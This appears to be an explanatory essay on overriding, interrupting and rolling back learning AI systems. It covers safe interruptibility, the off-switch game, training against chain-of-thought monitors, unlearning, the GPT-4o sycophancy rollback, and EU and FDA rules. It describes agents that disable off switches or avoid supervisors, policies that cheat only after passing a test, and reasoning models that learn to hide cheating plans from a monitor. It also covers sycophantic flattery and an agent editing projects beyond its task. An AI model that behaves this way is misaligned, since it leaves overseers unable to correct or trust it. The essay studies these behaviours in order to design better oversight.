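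Agents can also overreach when no request has been denied. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed others too. In the survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, but 40% sometimes let one run with little monitoring. One interviewee, with three hours left before a deadline, said they read nothing and only tested the result. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a permission request should show whether the action can be undone and how. That would help a hurried person decide which requests to read, as long as the information shown is accurate.

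### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act turns some of these choices into legal duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Providers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice anomalies
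- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, organisations using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement addresses the problem the Polish advisers had.

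The "safe state" requirement is sensible because a crude stop can be dangerous. But Article 14 sets no time limit, whereas Regulation 157 sets limits in seconds. A stop button's effectiveness depends on how quickly the system can do harm, so providers will have to work out the limit themselves.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

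Article 14 would not have applied directly to the Tempe car, because vehicles have their own approval rules, or to Knight's trading program, because share trading is not on the list of high-risk uses. The Act also largely exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so most training runs fall outside it. But if a high-risk system keeps learning after its release, the duty continues for as long as the system is in use, and the stop has to work on every later version.

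## What an override teaches the learner

A stop button that works on one checkpoint may fail on a later one, because the learner trains on the records of past stops. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot takes a shortcut through the kitchen and keeps bumping into cooks, so a supervisor stops it and steers it along the corridor instead. The robot might learn to do its task better by copying the corridor route. It might learn to avoid the cause of the override by staying out of the kitchen. Or it might learn to avoid the override itself by using the kitchen only when the supervisor is busy. All three lessons reduce the number of overrides, so the supervisor can't tell from the count which one the robot has learned. Which one it learns depends partly on the training algorithm and partly on how the software records the override.

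### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which matters more to its owners. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the walk to the door, a trip outside is worth

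0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

on average, which is less than 0.6. The robot learns to stay indoors and sort boxes, although its owners only wanted to keep it dry.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that trying to fix this by deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. In this example, the robot would learn from records in which it never rains.

Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy instead of an event in its surroundings. After someone presses the button, a fixed interruption policy, such as "stop moving", chooses the actions. The probability of action a in state s becomes

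θ × I(s) × π_INT(a) + (1 − θ × I(s)) × π(a)

Here π is the learner's own policy and π_INT is the interruption policy. I(s) is 1 if the learner should be interrupted in state s and 0 if not, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. A learner is safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, π comes to choose the actions that would be best if the learner were never interrupted again.

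Such a learner has no reason to resist or seek the button. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, points out that a learner can have either incentive. If shutdown is worth 0, a learner that expects a positive future reward gains by preventing it, and one that expects a negative reward gains by causing it.

Whether an algorithm has this property can depend on a single term in its formula. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard reinforcement learning methods, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), each of which predicts the future reward from taking action a in state s. After every step, they move the latest estimate towards a target:

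- Q-learning: reward + γ × (the highest Q in the next state)
- Sarsa: reward + γ × (the Q of the action that the system actually takes next)

The discount γ is below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the robot has just stepped outside, which earns 0, and γ is 0.9. Its table gives a value of 5 for carrying a box and 1 for standing still. It starts to rain, and the interruption policy makes the robot stand still. Q-learning uses the highest-valued next action, so its target for "step outside" is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which the interruption doesn't change. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes, so its target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and it learns that going outside leads to standing still. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, Safe Sarsa, is safely interruptible because it uses the action that the learner's own policy would have chosen next.

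Orseau and Armstrong also show how avoidance can become permanent. In their example, a learner can earn 0.9 per step by staying in one state, or 1 per step by entering a second state where a person may force it to take an action that earns nothing. With γ = 0.5, staying is worth 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and entering is worth 1 / 0.5 = 2 without interruptions. If at least half of the visits to the second state are interrupted, entering is worth less than 1.75. A learner that maximises the reward it actually receives will then stay away, so nobody interrupts it again.

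The guarantee for Q-learning requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state. A button that always worked would prevent this in the states where people interrupt, so the button has to fail sometimes. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets the probability that a press works to θ = 1 − c / ln(t) after t steps. With c = 1, about 7% of presses would still have no effect after a million steps. A smaller c makes failures rarer but slows the learner's exploration of the states where people interrupt.

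Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct, and they leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of learning a table of values, can easily be made safely interruptible. Developers commonly train language models with one type of policy search, policy-gradient methods. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy gradient, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible without modification, so the proof for Q-learning gives little assurance about large language models.

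### Learning to behave only when watched

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any case where the executed action may differ from the one the policy chose. It describes how a learner can avoid an override, either by changing its situation, for example by hiding from the supervisor or disabling the off switch, or by shaping its policy so that the supervisor sees nothing wrong.

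One of their experiments allows both. The learner first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the learner acts in reality, a supervisor tests its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the learner loses 3 points.

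Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms. Virtual Sarsa computes its target from the learner's own next choice, as Safe Sarsa does, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action the system actually takes. Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and favour those that earn the most reward. The last column is calculated from the rules of the game, and the bottom row shows an honest policy for comparison.

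| Algorithm | Preferred task | Behaviour in simulation | Intended behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Honest | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | Real | Honest | Honest | 1.8 |

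Each algorithm reached the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to cheat, and the supervisor kept catching them. Empirical Sarsa learned to avoid the real task, where the supervisor would intervene. Evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in the test and cheated afterwards. That policy received the most reward, so a developer who judged by reward would have chosen it. Langlois and Everitt consider the two algorithms that received the least reward arguably preferable, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

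How a learner responds to overrides depends on whether its target includes the effect of the override. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had attributed differences in how learners respond to whether an algorithm learns on-policy, meaning it evaluates the policy it is following, or off-policy. That distinction doesn't predict the response, because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still behaves like Q-learning.

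Leaving that effect out also has a drawback. In one gridworld, a bottle of whisky on the route gives a small reward but makes most of the learner's later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it because they ignored the interference with their actions. In another gridworld, a supervisor might stop the learner unless it first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Designers who want the right behaviour in both gridworlds have to decide which interference the learner should ignore and record the rest as ordinary consequences of its actions.

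These experiments used tiny worlds, and the proofs cover only learners that store a separate value for every state and action. Even in these worlds, individual runs of Virtual Sarsa sometimes changed strategy late in the off-switch test, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate. They suggest that their analysis could help prevent failures like the one in *Trial without Error*, where Saunders and colleagues penalised blocked actions. The penalty made the override part of the task, and the Road Runner learner found a way to die that the Blocker missed.

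### An override as a penalty

A supervisor often notices a mistake more easily than they can correct it well. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, HG-DAgger teaches the car to slam on the brakes. It would be better to teach the car to slow down earlier. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, therefore use the start of the override as the reward:

- −1 for the step just before the supervisor intervenes
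- 0 for every other step

Reinforcement learning then lowers the value of earlier actions that led to the penalty. With γ = 0.9, an action that always leads to a penalty of −1 three steps later has a value of −0.9³, or about −0.73, so the learner can learn to change course before the emergency. The supervisor may still drive for a few steps, and the software keeps those steps as data, but the learner doesn't have to copy them.

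Luo and colleagues tested this on a simulated hand that turns a pen and on two simulated walking robots. Trained policies at three skill levels acted as the supervisor. In the well-timed condition, the supervisor usually intervened when its action was clearly better than the learner's according to a separate value estimate. The table shows average scores, where a reference expert scores 100.

| Task | RLIF, well-timed overrides | RLIF, random overrides | HG-DAgger, override when actions differ | HG-DAgger, random overrides |
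|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 78 | 35 | 54 | 38 |
| Walker | 104 | 67 | 37 | 67 |
| Hopper | 109 | 91 | 49 | 51 |

With well-timed overrides, RLIF did much better than its supervisor. On the walker task, a supervisor who scored about 20 trained a policy that scored 103. But RLIF had better information than HG-DAgger in the comparison, because its simulated supervisor could recognise a good action without being able to perform one. With random overrides, RLIF was no better than HG-DAgger on two of the three tasks. The results are good evidence that a policy can learn from the timing of an override, but weaker evidence that RLIF would do better than HG-DAgger if both methods had the same supervisor.

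A person supervised the tests on a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5 mm tolerance, succeeding every time after six rounds of training, about 20 minutes in all. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95% of the time after seven rounds. So human timing can be good enough, at least when an expert watches a short task closely.

RLIF trains the learner to prevent overrides, which is dangerous because a harmful step that the supervisor doesn't notice earns 0, the same as a perfect movement. If a tired supervisor stops intervening, every action earns 0. In their theory, Luo and colleagues assume that the supervisor is more likely than not to step in when an action is clearly worse than the supervisor's own. Under that assumption, a falling override rate is a sign of progress, as it was in their simulations. In ordinary use, the team needs another measure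 of performance to tell progress from harm that the supervisor missed.

### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility removes the lesson from an override. Another approach makes the override informative, so that an agent that wants to serve a person has a reason to accept it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this as a game with one robot and one human. The robot has three options:

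- act at once and bypass the human, which is worth U to the human
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

The robot wants what is best for the human but doesn't know U. Suppose it believes that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

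If the robot waits, a perfect human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The decision gives the robot free information about U.

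Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. The human allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

Waiting is worth more than acting, which has a value of 2, only if e is below 0.4. At e = 0.5 the human chooses at random, so waiting is worth 1, half the value of acting. It would be worth the same if a random event triggered the off switch half the time.

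Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow different error rates for good and bad actions, which suits real reviewers better. If the human blocks a good action with probability f and lets a bad one through with probability m, waiting in this example is worth

6 × (1 − f) − 4 × m

For a reviewer who approves nearly everything, with f = 3% and m = 86%, this comes to 2.38. The robot still gains slightly by waiting, because stopping a few bad actions outweighs losing even fewer good ones. It would have no incentive to wait if the reviewer blocked good and bad actions equally often.

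### Certain agents and fallible people

The incentive to wait shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. With payoffs of +10 and −10, waiting is worthwhile only while the human's error rate is lower than the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting pays if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% |
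| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10e | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | never |

A robot that is certain has nothing to learn from the human, so any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable its off switch. This is a serious problem for a system that is still learning, because training tends to make it more confident, and it may still be wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that designers should build in the right amount of uncertainty about the goal. They acknowledge that more uncertainty isn't always better, because a robot with very vague beliefs can't identify which action is worth proposing, and the loss grows with the number of actions to choose from. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

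This reply depends on the designers getting the robot's beliefs right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which a programming error in the reward model removes the robot's incentive to obey. The wider theory behind the game is CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), in which a robot learns a person's goals while helping them. Carey prefers a robot that obeys as long as one small, verified component works, even if the robot's beliefs about human goals are wrong. That requirement seems safer, because people are most likely to need the off switch when those beliefs are wrong.

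The other main objection is that people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a self-driving car should sometimes refuse to defer, such as when it takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, because giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. They also analyse a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, which makes the errors less harmful. But reviewers also approve dangerous commands, and a robot that overestimates their error rate would bypass people whose judgement it should have trusted.

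The game also makes the human the only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot could learn U another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study robots that know things the human doesn't, and find that limited communication between the two can make the robot defer less, even though it reduces the gap in knowledge.

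*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent complies with shutdown if four conditions hold, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed. Real supervisors will often fail to meet the first of these conditions because false alarms lead them to request needless shutdowns.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses five criteria for corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction and shutdown. It proves that no single reward can satisfy all five in every setting where the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its reward. It instead proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that no gain on the task can outweigh a breach of a safety rule. Developers would still have to train a system to follow that order.

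Later experiments with language models have had mixed results, with some models accepting shutdown and others sometimes interfering with it.

### Training against a monitor

A monitor's verdict can also act as an override if the training software turns it into a penalty. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model on programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail, and it often wrote its plan in its chain of thought. A second language model that read this reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while a monitor that saw only the actions caught 60%.

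The researchers then lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged the model's reasoning. A small amount of this training helped, but with more of it, the model still cheated often and learned to leave its intention to cheat out of its reasoning, so the monitor no longer caught it.

An invented example shows why training can favour hidden cheating. Suppose a successful run gets a reward of 1, a failed run gets 0 and a flagged run gets −1. Honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, and cheating always passes the tests. The monitor flags 95% of the cheating runs in which the model states its plan and 10% of those in which it doesn't.

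| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.20 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Cheating with a stated plan | 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.9 |
| Cheating without a stated plan | 0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 1 = 0.8 |

A larger penalty would help here, but only because the monitor still catches some of the silent cheating. For honest work to earn more reward than silent cheating, the penalty would have to exceed 7, or 79 if the monitor caught just 1% of the silent cheating. Honest work would receive the same penalty whenever the monitor raised a false alarm.

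Baker and colleagues recommend against applying strong training pressure directly to the chain of thought, even if avoiding it makes the model behave less well in other respects. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who supported this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which asked developers to consider how their training decisions affect whether people can still monitor a model's reasoning. Companies also have to check that their software keeps reasoning out of the reward, since Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that some of its runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought.

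Engineers can act on what a model's reasoning reveals while keeping that reasoning out of the reward. If monitoring shows that a model plans to skip the tests, they can repair the tests so that skipping them no longer earns reward. This removes the reason to cheat without rewarding the model for leaving its plan out of its reasoning. However, a team that keeps changing the training until the monitor stops flagging problems may still select a model that hides its intentions. The team can guard against this by reserving a second monitor or a set of expert readings for checking the finished checkpoint, and never using it to make training decisions.

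## Undoing a harmful update

Some bad habits will get past the checks on a finished checkpoint and reach users. Blocking single actions is then no longer enough, because every new task runs on the policy that learned the habit. The team has to replace that policy, usually by returning to an earlier checkpoint.

### How a rollback works

Suppose a coding assistant gets a new checkpoint every five hours, as at Cursor, and users notice that it has begun to delete failing tests instead of repairing the code. A careful rollback has six steps:

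1. Find the last good checkpoint. Every checkpoint passed the existing tests, so the team first has to write a test for the new habit and run it on the stored copies.
2. Restore that checkpoint, along with the instructions and tools it used. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, restore those too, since the habit may survive in them.
3. Set aside the data gathered since then. The team needs it as evidence but should not train on it.
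4. Find the cause, such as a reward that counts passing tests without checking how many tests remain.
5. Retrain from the restored checkpoint with the cause removed.
6. Read a fresh random sample from the new checkpoint before releasing it.

The first step, finding where the habit began, requires reviewing only a few checkpoints. If the current checkpoint is bad and the one from 64 updates ago (about 13 days) was good, the team can review the one halfway between them, then keep halving the remaining range until they find the point, which takes six reviews. Suppose the assistant deletes tests in 0.5% of relevant tasks before that point and 5% after it. In 200 transcripts, reviewers would expect to find one case before and ten after, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. At five minutes per transcript, reviewing six checkpoints takes 100 hours, compared with 1,050 hours for all 63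 checkpoints in between.

This shortcut assumes that a habit stays once it has appeared. The Pong learner in *Trial without Error* kept forgetting and relearning what to avoid, and mentions of goblins in the output of OpenAI's models became more common gradually, over several models. In such cases there may be no clear last good checkpoint, and the team has to go back further and lose more useful training.

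If engineers filter the newer data in the third step and reuse whatever looks harmless, they may still pass the harmful habit to the restored model. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told a language model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained another copy of the same original model on those numbers. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the training data never mentioned animals. The effect generally didn't appear when the two models had different origins. A restored checkpoint and its harmful successor share an origin, so text written by the successor may carry the habit even when a search finds nothing wrong with it. The experiment doesn't show how strong this effect would be in an ordinary training mix.

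### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring a checkpoint changes only what the system does next. It doesn't recall emails the system has already sent or reverse what people have done on its bad advice. Some users will also have come to rely on the withdrawn version, and the rollback removes improvements they wanted along with the harmful behavior.

If a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. A habit can also pass to later models through training data, as the goblins did.

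Harm can spread before anyone has time to review it. Microsoft launched an experimental chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and apologised two days later for its offensive tweets, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times by the time Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Reading them all at five seconds per tweet would have taken one person 133 hours.

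Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a vulnerability. Some of the tweets only repeated what users had told Tay to say, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour was learned. Switching Tay off could not remove the screenshots people had already shared.

### Removing a single lesson

A rollback discards everything the model has learned since the chosen checkpoint. Unlearning tries to remove one lesson and keep the rest. A basic method trains the model further to minimise

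loss = λ × (error on material to keep) − (error on material to forget)

Because of the minus sign, training rewards the model for getting the unwanted material wrong, and λ sets how strongly training protects everything else. But a lesson is spread over many parameters that also do other work, so engineers can't erase it separately. Training may also stop the model from giving an answer without removing the underlying knowledge.

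*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) shows how easily the knowledge can return. The researchers took models that had undergone unlearning and rounded their parameters to four bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. When the unlearning methods were designed to preserve general ability, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose before rounding and 83% after. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding often cancelled the change, just as 0.52 and 0.49 both become 0.5 when rounded to one decimal place.

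Further training can also restore what a model has unlearned. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, report that a few steps of fine-tuning can reverse current unlearning methods. They deliberately retrained their models on the forgotten material, but if a system keeps learning, its ordinary data might include similar material. Their remedy partly scrambles the model's parameters and then trains it to imitate the outputs of the unlearned version. On artificial language and arithmetic tasks, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch without the material, though the method still used 60–80% as much computing power as training from scratch.

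Keeping harmful material out of the training data seems to work better than trying to undo its effects later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the data. Their models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training meant to teach them the material, over ten times as many as models with safeguards added later.

All three studies dealt mainly with knowledge or skills, and a habit such as flattery might be easier or harder to remove. Still, their results favour going back to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the harmful data, since that copy never learned from it. Unlearning is more attractive when the last good checkpoint is months old or when none exists.

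### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a recent version to return to when an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company started releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, finished on Friday, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

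The episode lasted about five days, which is fast for a service with 500 million weekly users (a figure from OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), but long enough for the model to do damage. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model endorsing harmful statements.

OpenAI blames a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. They included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changes to memory and data freshness. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

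Suppose, for example, that the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals based on user approval give them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (either of two changes alone) | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% (both changes) | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The candid answer still ranks above the flattering one after either change alone, but below it after both. Engineers who tested only one change at a time would approve both. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither post describes confirming it by retraining the model without each change.

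Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations had shown no cause for concern, though none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test, a comparison of two versions in live use, seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward had trained the model to earn good ratings of the same kind. A model that had learned to please people would therefore be expected to do well.

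The experienced staff who talk to each new OpenAI model before launch were less happy with the update. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, thinks the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. That seems right, although it is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had found earlier models slightly off when nothing serious was wrong. Even so, a vague warning can justify a delay when a bad launch would do much more harm than the delay. By the same rule as for stopping an agent, if a bad launch does 19 times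 as much harm as a needless delay, waiting is better whenever the chance of a serious problem exceeds 5%.

Until that spring, OpenAI's release-blocking safety tests had focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and it had used measures of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. The company then committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect measurements or testers' impressions. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and, for some models, an earlier trial with volunteers. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 suggests that behaviour can now stop a launch, although deception and exceeding authority are far more obvious reasons than a slightly odd tone.

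### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

OpenAI wrote its new rule after the harm, but US medical regulation lets a manufacturer set the rules for an update before building it. Normally, a manufacturer needs new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which would be slow for software that improves through frequent retraining. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that Congress therefore gave the FDA authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes listed in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

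The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), published that August, which is not legally binding. Like the FDA's December 2024 edition, it recommends three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, separately and together

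Under the 2024 edition, the protocol should cover data, retraining, performance tests and release, with pass marks set in advance. If a change fails and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and leave the change out. The FDA also asks whether there will be criteria or a plan for rolling back an update, and whether the manufacturer will rerun old patient data through the updated model and tell patients if the results differ in a way that matters to their care.

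One especially useful recommendation for a system that keeps changing is that the manufacturer compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose a patient monitor originally detects 90% of emergencies, and each update is allowed to lose up to two percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the previous one, five updates could all pass and together lower detection to 80%. If it also applied the two-point limit to the original, it would reject any version below 88%.

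Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original. Its developers also had to show that it did no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. The model stays fixed between updates. The FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far those updates can go.

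Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%), but it uses a different count of devices. Dabek and colleagues consider the low use a missed opportunity and conclude that unidentified barriers remain. Public summaries described all the recommended elements, including how users would hear about changes, for only 72% of the plans, so outsiders often can't check what a manufacturer has promised.

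### Feedback loops under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Developers must also take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

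Suppose recruitment software learns from the performance of the people it helped to hire. If it wrongly rejects applicants from one college, the company never sees how well they would have done the job, so the software gets no evidence of its mistake. Retraining on the new hires would reinforce the error. Interviewing a small random share of rejected applicants would help reveal the mistake, which is also why reviewers need to read some unflagged transcripts.

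The duty is sensible, but Article 15 does not specify how long a provider should keep old checkpoints or how quickly it must be able to restore one. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions. Like the Act's rules on human oversight, Article 15 does not yet apply to high-risk systems.

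The Act also has a counterpart to the FDA's plans. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, unless the provider defined the change during the first assessment. The Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition has to be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out, so a vague one could cover almost any update.

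### Changes nobody foresaw

The main criticism of change control plans is that they cover only changes someone thought of beforehand, while a learning system may change in ways nobody planned. The FDA recommends that plans include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

Defenders can reply that the limit is deliberate. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, so it is not approved by default. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to detect instability better and finds that the monitor can now also predict it. The plan did not cover prediction, so the manufacturer needs a new authorization to offer it.

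This answers the criticism for new uses that the manufacturer notices. It works less well when a planned change has an effect nobody tested for. Suppose OpenAI had written a plan in early 2025 that allowed training on user ratings if the usual evaluations and A/B tests came out well. The April update might well have passed, since the plan would have lacked a sycophancy test for the same reason the real review lacked one.

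A team that monitors a new version after release and has a rollback procedure has some protection, because it can restore the old version before it understands what went wrong. The FDA's questions about unexpected performance problems and previously unknown risks serve this purpose. But someone still has to notice the problem, and the plan should let them act on a vague complaint. It could, for example, require a delay whenever two expert testers independently find a new version worse, even if neither can explain why.
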